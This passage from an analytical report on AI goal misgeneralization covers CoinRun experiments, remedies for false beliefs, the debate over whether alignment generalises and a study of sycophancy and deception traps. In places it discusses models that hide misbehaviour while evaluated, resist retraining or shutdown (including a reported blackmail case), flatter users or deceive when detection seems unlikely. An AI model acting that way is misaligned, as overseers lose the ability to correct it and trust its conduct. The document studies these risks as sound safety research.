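People may also make the reverse mistake and punish an agent whose only fault is a false belief. Suppose the designers see the mistaken coin-seeker run past a coin to the end wall, and start subtracting points whenever it touches the wall. Further training could correct its belief about where coins are. It could also leave that belief unchanged and teach the agent to avoid walls, which would earn the same reward as long as no coins lie beside them. In that case, the punishment would have given the agent a new, wrong goal. On a level from the original game, where the coin is next to the wall, it might then stop short of a coin that it used to collect.

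This is a prediction, not an experimental result, but it is more worrying because old values persist in sequential training. An aversion learned this way could outlast the false belief that led to the punishment.

Similarly, if the town fines the newcomer 0.5 for each refusal, she will trust strangers, because she expects to lose only 0.4 by doing so. Person B will comply too, for the same reason. The town can't tell from their compliance what either believes. If the newcomer finds an excuse that avoids the fine, she can go back to refusing before she has learned anything about her neighbours.

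Ngo and colleagues warn that penalising misbehaviour can reward subtler misbehaviour, because an agent learns which kinds go unnoticed. They mention simulated organisms that evolved to recognise when they were being evaluated, stop the unwanted behaviour, and resume it afterwards. Likewise, a language model punished for writing that a real target was simulated might stop writing it and attack anyway. Accurate grading doesn't remove this risk, because training could still produce the evaluation simulator that Friedl and colleagues describe.

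### Asking for help

An agent that recognises an unfamiliar situation could let a mentor decide what to do. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tested this in CoinRun with 1,000 random seeds. The mentor was a second agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, that chose the move whenever the first agent requested help.

The researchers first had the agent ask for help when it was unsure of its next move, and they tested five measures of uncertainty. With each measure, the agent did better than it did without help, even when it asked rarely. But it asked mostly at the far wall, after it had passed the coin, and seldom when the coin came into view.

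The agent's uncertainty at the bare wall doesn't show that it wanted the coin. It may have expected a coin there, but it could also have been uncertain because the wall always had a coin beside it in training, which made a bare wall unfamiliar.

The researchers next tried an anomaly detector that looked for unusual screens or unusual activity inside the agent's network. This worked better, especially when it monitored internal activity. Yet an agent that asked for help at random moments did about as well as one using the detector, and clearly better than one that asked when unsure of its move. Random requests probably helped because many came early, while the mentor could still lead the agent to the coin.

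To find out how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two policies directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. Designers normally couldn't do this because they wouldn't have the test levels in advance. Both policies beat every other method. The policy given the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the first agent's internal activity asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where coins often lay.

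The researchers conclude that the agent's internal activity doesn't represent the coin at all. Their evidence is indirect. The second policy may have ignored a faint trace of the coin because asking near ledges worked well enough. If the researchers are right, the network has no information about the coin's position for a designer to correct, and only further training would help.

Asking for help changed neither the agent's beliefs nor its goal, so the agent would still need the mentor on every new level. The method also depends on the agent being unsure, and an agent with an outdated prior may be confident. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an alternative that doesn't rely on a single agent's confidence. Developers keep several models that all fit the training data and consult a person when the models disagree. In CoinRun, a model that heads for the coin and one that heads for the wall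 would disagree as soon as they passed a coin. But the system may ask too often if it requires unanimity. If it averages the models instead, the result may depend heavily on how much weight each one starts with.

### Which remedy to try first

The choice between a cheap remedy and a thorough one depends on how likely each fault is. Suppose that giving an agent information costs 1 and cures only a false belief, while retraining costs 10 and cures both a false belief and a wrong goal. Let *b* be the probability that the fault is a false belief. A developer who tries information first always pays 1, and also pays for retraining if the information fails. Trying information first is cheaper when

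1 + (1 − *b*) × 10 < 10

which means that *b* must be greater than 0.1. Even if a wrong goal is much the likelier explanation, information is worth a try.

Now suppose that a failed trial also does harm that costs 20, because the agent goes on acting badly while the developer waits to see whether the information has worked. The condition becomes

1 + (1 − *b*) × (10 + 20) < 10

and *b* must be greater than 0.7. The same developer with the same evidence should now retrain at once unless she is fairly confident that the agent's goal is sound. If she can run the trial in a sealed test that limits the harm to 2, the threshold falls to 0.25.

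These figures assume that information always corrects a false belief. If it works only half the time, perhaps because the agent has a strong prior, the thresholds double. Without the harm, *b* must exceed 0.2. With a harm of 20, *b* would have to exceed 1.4, so trying information first is never worthwhile.

The example also shows what a diagnosis is worth. Suppose that *b* is 0.5, information always corrects a false belief, and a perfect test could identify the fault before the developer chose a remedy. With the test, her cost would be 1 half the time and 10 the other half, or 5.5 on average. Without the harm, trying information first costs 6 on average, so the test is worth only 0.5. With the harm included, her best option without the test is to retrain immediately at a cost of 10, so the test is worth 4.5.

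## Whether the failure corrects itself

A developer could also do nothing and hope that the agent will learn from its mistakes or that a more capable successor won't make them. Several writers on AI risk think this hope is reasonable for false beliefs but not for wrong goals, because they expect more capable systems to correct their own beliefs while keeping their goals.

### Why beliefs and goals might differ

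Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known version of the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). When an agent has a wrong belief, he writes, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". An agent whose whole way of forming beliefs is faulty will predict badly on many subjects, and training that penalises bad predictions will tend to repair the fault. Nothing similar corrects a wrong goal, because many goals fit the training cases equally well and an agent can hold any of them consistently. Yudkowsky concludes that once an AI's capabilities begin to generalise far beyond its training, they will generalise further than its *alignment*, the match between its goals and what people want.

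In CoinRun, if an agent seeks the coin and expects it at the wall, its expectation is wrong each time it gets there and finds no coin. If the agent's goal is to reach the wall, it has achieved that goal even without the coin, so it has no error to correct.

Soares argues in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that minds with different starting points tend to arrive at good reasoning, because very different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately. Good reasoning is compatible with many goals, however, and he argues that nothing similar moves an AI's goal towards what its designers want. He imagines developers who train an AI not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and also to accept being shut down. When the AI becomes much more capable, he expects the training against wishful thinking to hold, because accurate beliefs help with almost any goal. He expects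 the training about shutdown to fail, because an AI that has been shut down can't pursue its goal. His main evidence comes from human evolution. Clever people are eager to have more accurate beliefs, but they don't want to stop enjoying food and eat only to have more descendants.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from Goodfire AI, gives a more detailed example. Suppose training taught a model that answers to logarithm problems usually begin with a 2. When the model uses this rule to design a bridge, the bridge behaves wrongly in a simulated storm, so the model looks for the mistake and finds it. Now suppose training taught the model to be nice but also to make people depend on it. If the model notices this second desire, it may keep the desire, drop it, or drop the niceness instead. Its present desires determine which it does, because no failed simulation shows that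 a desire is wrong.

Others expect goals to generalise well. Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. He points out that developers often build a reward model, which scores a system's outputs, by adding a small component to a much larger network that does the difficult processing. If judgement is that easy to learn, it should generalise further than the skills needed to act on it.

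Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that training can remove bad plans directly. If an AI secretly plans to kill someone, they say, the plan needs circuitry inside the network, and *gradient descent*, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, can reshape that circuitry. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* quotes this argument and disputes it, replying that developers still have to find an AI that pursues their target rather than something that merely accompanied it in training.

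Millidge gives good evidence that a system can learn to judge what people value, but a system can judge well without pursuing what it judges to be good. Soares makes this point about language models that answer moral questions correctly. In this report's terms, knowing what people value is a belief. It becomes a goal only if it determines which outcomes the system pursues, as it would in a planner that scored its plans with an accurate reward model. The small size of reward models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely on what the larger network has already learned.

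*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of this dispute, reconciles the two sides partly by noting that they assume different amounts of AI autonomy. People who supervise an AI closely can correct it using their own judgement, which helps a great deal when judging is easy. An AI that learns and acts with little supervision may never receive those corrections.

### How long an outdated belief lasts

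The newcomer's case shows how much the belief half of the claim depends on circumstances. She needs about 7 encounters to pass her threshold if her prior has the weight of ten strangers, and about 67 if it has the weight of a hundred. At one encounter a week, the first takes less than two months and the second more than a year. If she trusts nobody and sees nobody else's results, her estimate never changes.

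Statisticians describe such priors with a *Beta distribution*, Beta(*a*, *b*), where *a* is the number of honest strangers and *b* is the number of cheats. The lighter prior is Beta(3, 7) and the heavier is Beta(30, 70).

She might trust a few strangers to learn about them, even though she expects to lose by it. With a Beta(3, 7) belief, she gives about a 9% chance that more than half of strangers are honest, so a few trials may be worth the losses if she expects hundreds of dealings. With Beta(30, 70), which takes more evidence to change, the chance is below one in ten thousand, so she has almost no reason to experiment.

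Bad luck can create the same trap for someone who starts out nearly right. Suppose another woman arrives with Beta(6, 4), a mean of 0.6, and starts to trust strangers. If betrayals ever outnumber honoured dealings by two, her estimate falls to 0.5 and she no longer expects to gain by trusting. She stops dealing with strangers and never finds out that she was unlucky, although she followed Bayes' rule throughout. If the true rate of honoured dealings is 0.8, the probability that this ever happens is (0.2/0.8)², or one in sixteen.

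### Four conditions for correction

For a false belief to stop causing bad behaviour, information has to get from the world to the agent's actions. This requires four things:

- **Evidence arrives.** The agent has to observe something that would be unlikely if its belief were true.
- **The truth is among the hypotheses it considers.** Otherwise the evidence can only move it from one false belief to another.
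- **Something can be updated.** The agent needs a memory, or weights that continue to change.
- **Action follows belief.** The corrected belief has to influence what the agent does.

Greater capability helps most by widening the range of hypotheses an agent can consider. An agent with a richer world model can consider that strangers differ between towns, or that an exercise has leaked onto the real internet. Capability helps less when the agent can represent a possibility but gives it zero probability. For example, the mistaken coin-seeker can represent a coin halfway along the level but is certain that any such coin is decoration.

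Capability also helps an agent obtain evidence, by letting it plan experiments and draw conclusions from small signs. For example, a perceptive newcomer might learn a lot from the parcels on her neighbours' doorsteps. But a capable agent looks for evidence only if it expects what it finds to be worth the effort, and a false belief can make the search seem pointless.

Whether a system can update its beliefs depends mostly on its design. Making a feedforward network larger doesn't give it memory between moves. A language model can revise its conclusions within a conversation, but if its weights are fixed and nobody stores what it learned, it starts the next conversation with the old belief.

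Capability also doesn't guarantee that a model will act on what it believes. After Mythos 5 received evidence that its target might be real, it acknowledged the possibility far more often but took outside actions about as often as before. The incident also counts against Soares's expectation that training against wishful thinking will hold, because a very capable model explained away evidence that was inconvenient for its task. But he was writing about much more capable systems, so one incident doesn't refute him.

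Replacing an agent with a more capable one may not supply any of the missing conditions. If developers train a larger network on the original CoinRun levels, every coin in its training is still at the right-hand end. The network could get better at jumping without learning anything about where else coins might be.

### What theories of learning predict

In 1962, the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about the *merging of opinions*. Suppose one person knows the true probabilities of everything she will observe, and another has a different prior. If the second person gives a positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive, including events about an endless series of observations, their predictions will almost certainly become nearly the same as they observe more.

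Suppose the newcomer gives every whole percentage from 0 to 100 a nonzero probability of being the rate of honesty. If she sees enough dealings, her predictions will approach those of someone who knows that the rate is 80%. If she starts with a Beta distribution instead, she doesn't strictly meet the theorem's condition, because a Beta distribution gives probability zero to any exact rate, but her estimate still converges on the true rate.

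The theorem guarantees agreement only about what she will observe. If she refuses to deal with strangers, she and a better-informed neighbour can agree perfectly that she will see no dealings with them tomorrow, yet disagree about what would happen if she trusted one.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine described this situation in 1993 as a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Each player in a game does what is best given her beliefs, and nothing she observes contradicts them, but they can still be wrong about what would happen if she acted differently. The newcomer's refusals meet this definition because they make sense given her belief and produce no evidence against it.

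More evidence can free her from that trap, but not from the one Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo described in 2016. In a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, the agent's model of the world may be *misspecified*, meaning that none of the hypotheses the agent considers is true. The agent settles on the hypothesis that best fits the data its own actions produce, and those actions are the best ones according to that hypothesis.

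Suppose that tradesmen honour trust 80% of the time, but only 45% of the time when a customer insists on a penalty clause, because they resent it. The newcomer assumes that their honesty doesn't depend on the clause. It halves her loss if a tradesman cheats but costs her 0.15 in legal fees. If she always insists on it, she sees an honesty rate of 45% and values her options as follows:

- with the clause: 0.45 − 0.55 × 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.025
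- without the clause: 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10

She therefore keeps insisting on the clause, and further dealings will not change her mind. If she had started without it, she would have seen a rate of 80% and valued a dealing at 0.55 with the clause and 0.6 without it, so she would have continued without it. Both habits are Berk-Nash equilibria, although she earns 0.6 per dealing without the clause and only 0.025 with it. She could escape the worse equilibrium by trying a few dealings without the clause, but only if she also became willing to consider that the clause affects how people treat her.

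### "Epistemic Traps"

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu et al., 2026) applies this theory to AI systems. One of its models concerns *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. The agent's goal is approval, and it can either agree with the user or correct him. In reality, agreeing earns approval with probability *s* and correcting with probability *h*. In the agent's model, a single number θ sets both probabilities, θ for agreeing and 1 − θ for correcting, so the agent can't represent a user who usually likes both.

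If the agent agrees a share *a* of the time, the value of θ that best fits its experience is

θ = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *h*)

It agrees when θ is above 0.5 and corrects when θ is below 0.5. The table works through four cases.

| Approval for agreeing (*s*) | Approval for correcting (*h*) | Agent with the one-number model | Agent with accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | Corrects | Corrects |
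| 60% | 90% | Can settle on either | Corrects |
| 20% | 40% | Keeps switching | Corrects |
| 80% | 30% | Agrees | Agrees |

In the second case, an agent that always agrees gets approval 60% of the time and concludes that correcting users would get approval only 40% of the time. In the third, whichever action the agent tries does badly, so the other always looks better. An agent with accurate beliefs corrects users whenever *h* is greater than *s*. If the agent uses the one-number model, developers can be sure of corrections only if *h* is above 0.5 and *s* is below 0.5.

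In a second model, an agent earns 10 points for honesty and 100 for successful deception, but loses 100 if it is caught deceiving. It therefore expects to score more by deceiving if it thinks its chance of getting caught is below 45%. Xu and colleagues limit the agent to a range of possible beliefs about this chance. If the whole range lies below 45%, the agent goes on deceiving however often it gets caught, and if the whole range lies above 45%, it is always honest. If the range includes 45% and the true risk is above 45%, honesty is stable, but an honest agent never learns the risk of deception. It could therefore come to hold an optimistic belief that nothing in its experience contradicts.

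### What the experiments measured

The researchers tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In the sycophancy experiment, users made false statements, such as that the Earth is flat, and each model chose whether to agree or correct them. The researchers told each model to maximise a satisfaction score and to look at what had earned approval so far. They varied *s* and *h* over a 10-by-10 grid, with ten runs of 50 rounds at each point. The models saw only their last ten rounds.

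The results broadly matched the theory. The models reliably corrected users when *h* was high and *s* was low. They varied more between runs when both were high and switched most often when both were low.

A rule with no beliefs could produce much of this pattern. An agent that repeats whatever earned approval and switches after disapproval would also mostly correct users when only correction does well, and switch most when neither action does. This rule is worse at explaining why some runs got stuck on agreement when both actions did well. But an agent with an accurate model that rarely experimented could get stuck there too. The researchers assumed that the models confused agreement with satisfaction. They recorded the models' actions but not how much approval the models expected from the action they hadn't chosen.

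In the deception experiment, the researchers set the models' beliefs through instructions. They told one group that the risk of getting caught was below 10% and added, "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". These models kept choosing deception nearly every time, even when they were always caught. A second group, told that the risk was above 90%, almost never chose deception, even when deception was never caught. A third group was told to estimate the risk from experience but keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. It deceived less as the true risk rose, but often didn't stop completely when that risk was above 45%.

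The models behaved as if they held false beliefs, but the experiment does not show that they did, because a model that simply followed its instructions would have behaved the same way. A more capable model might even be better at following an instruction not to learn, so the results are weak evidence on whether more capable models correct their beliefs. The cautious group's instructions also included "Safety is your highest priority", which could change a model's goal as well as its estimate of the risk. The models saw only the last ten rounds, so a model in the third group that had been honest for ten rounds no longer had any record of getting caught. It might have tried deception again because that record was gone rather than because its beliefs were stuck.

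A better test would create the belief through experience. The researchers could let a model deceive safely for many rounds, then raise the risk without announcing it, keeping the full record of past rounds visible to the model. Before each choice, they could ask the model to bet on whether deception would succeed. If it kept betting on success after repeated failures, that would be much better evidence of an outdated prior. If it deceived even when it bet on failure, its beliefs about the risk would not explain the deception.

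Xu and colleagues propose making systems safe by designing them so they can't be optimistic about risk. This might prevent deception, but the agent in their model has no objection to deceiving people. If its true chance of getting caught fell to 20%, accurate beliefs would make it deceive. Forcing it to overestimate the risk would hide an unwanted goal behind a false belief. Better evidence or a more accurate successor could bring the deception back.

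### Whether wrong goals stay wrong

Greater capability can make a wrong goal harder to correct, because a capable agent may have a reason to protect its goal. Suppose an edge-seeker understood that its developers planned to retrain it as a coin-seeker. It now reaches the right-hand end on every level, but after retraining it would do so only on the 10% of levels where the coin is there. Its current goal would then be met 90% less often, so it would avoid retraining if it could do so without sacrificing much. The real CoinRun agent can't reason this way because it has no concept of being in training.

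Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let itself be shut down without trying to cause the shutdown. This is evidence that the problem is hard for agents that consistently pursue outcomes, but not that every trained system will resist shutdown. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive who planned to replace it, which is consistent with resisting shutdown but could have had other causes.

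Further training can change a goal even if the agent would rather keep it. Belrose and Pope's argument is strongest here, because developers can adjust a network's weights directly and don't need to persuade it. But gradient descent weakens a wrong goal only if the goal lowers the training score. On CoinRun's original levels, the edge-seeker gets every coin, so training puts no pressure on it to change. A secret plan may reduce reward by using some of the network's capacity, but the reduction could be very small. Training on levels that separate the coin from the wall creates much stronger pressure, though some goals persist through later training stages.

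More training can also damage a good goal if the later reward is flawed. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* imagines an AI with something like human empathy that sometimes stops during training to ask whether endless maths exercises are the best use of its time. It would earn slightly less reward than an AI that cared only about the exercises, so training would favour the less empathetic AI. The essay argues that almost any demanding task teaches a system something about how to think, but that developers have to design the reward precisely to teach it the right goal.

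An agent could avoid much of this problem if its goal were to do what its designers meant. It could then treat "reach the right-hand end" as a guess about their intentions. Suppose it assigns a probability of 90% to this guess and 10% to the coin, and a designer then says she meant the coin. If the agent expects such statements to be right 95% of the time, the odds in favour of the coin rise from 1:9 to 19:9, a probability of about 68%. Another equally reliable and independent statement would raise the probability to nearly 98%. Capability helps such an agent because a more capable agent can learn more from what people say and do.

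*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* accepts this possibility but points out that developers first have to give the agent the goal of doing what the designers meant, and make it outweigh the agent's other goals. Training on the original CoinRun levels couldn't do this. The coin is always at the end of those levels, so an agent earns the same reward whether it is trying to get the coin, reach the end, or do what the designers meant.

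The agent's guess must also meet the four conditions for correcting a belief. Yudkowsky warns that people who rate an AI's behaviour make systematic errors, so an agent that learns their ratings perfectly also learns those errors. If its model treats approval and intention as the same thing, more ratings will make it better at winning approval, but it won't learn that the two differ. The newcomer makes the same kind of mistake about the penalty clause, whose effect she can't learn because her model has no way to represent it.

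### When the asymmetry holds

The claim that outdated beliefs correct themselves but wrong goals persist best fits an agent that keeps learning while it pursues a fixed goal, in a world where its mistakes show up as failures to get what it wants. Its beliefs should improve as long as it tries enough alternatives, considers the true explanation and acts on what it learns. Its goal should persist if the goal is not itself a guess about what someone else wants, and if the agent either gets no further training on cases that expose the goal or can resist such training. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with such agents, and it is reasonable to expect the claim to hold for these agents, though the evidence is mostly argument and analogy.

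For other agents, the asymmetry can disappear or reverse. A CoinRun agent with fixed weights corrects neither a false belief nor a wrong goal. The newcomer may keep an outdated belief for decades. In contrast, a few varied training levels might have prevented an AI agent from learning the wrong goal. An agent that tries to do what its designers meant can revise its immediate goal as readily as it revises its beliefs.

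Some false beliefs also hinder an agent more than others. An agent that needs a bridge to stand has a reason to correct a mistaken estimate of its strength. But if an agent wrongly believes that the computer it is attacking is simulated, the harm falls on the computer's owner, and the attack may succeed just as well. Such a belief can survive even in a very capable agent, because correcting it would protect other people without helping the agent reach its goal.
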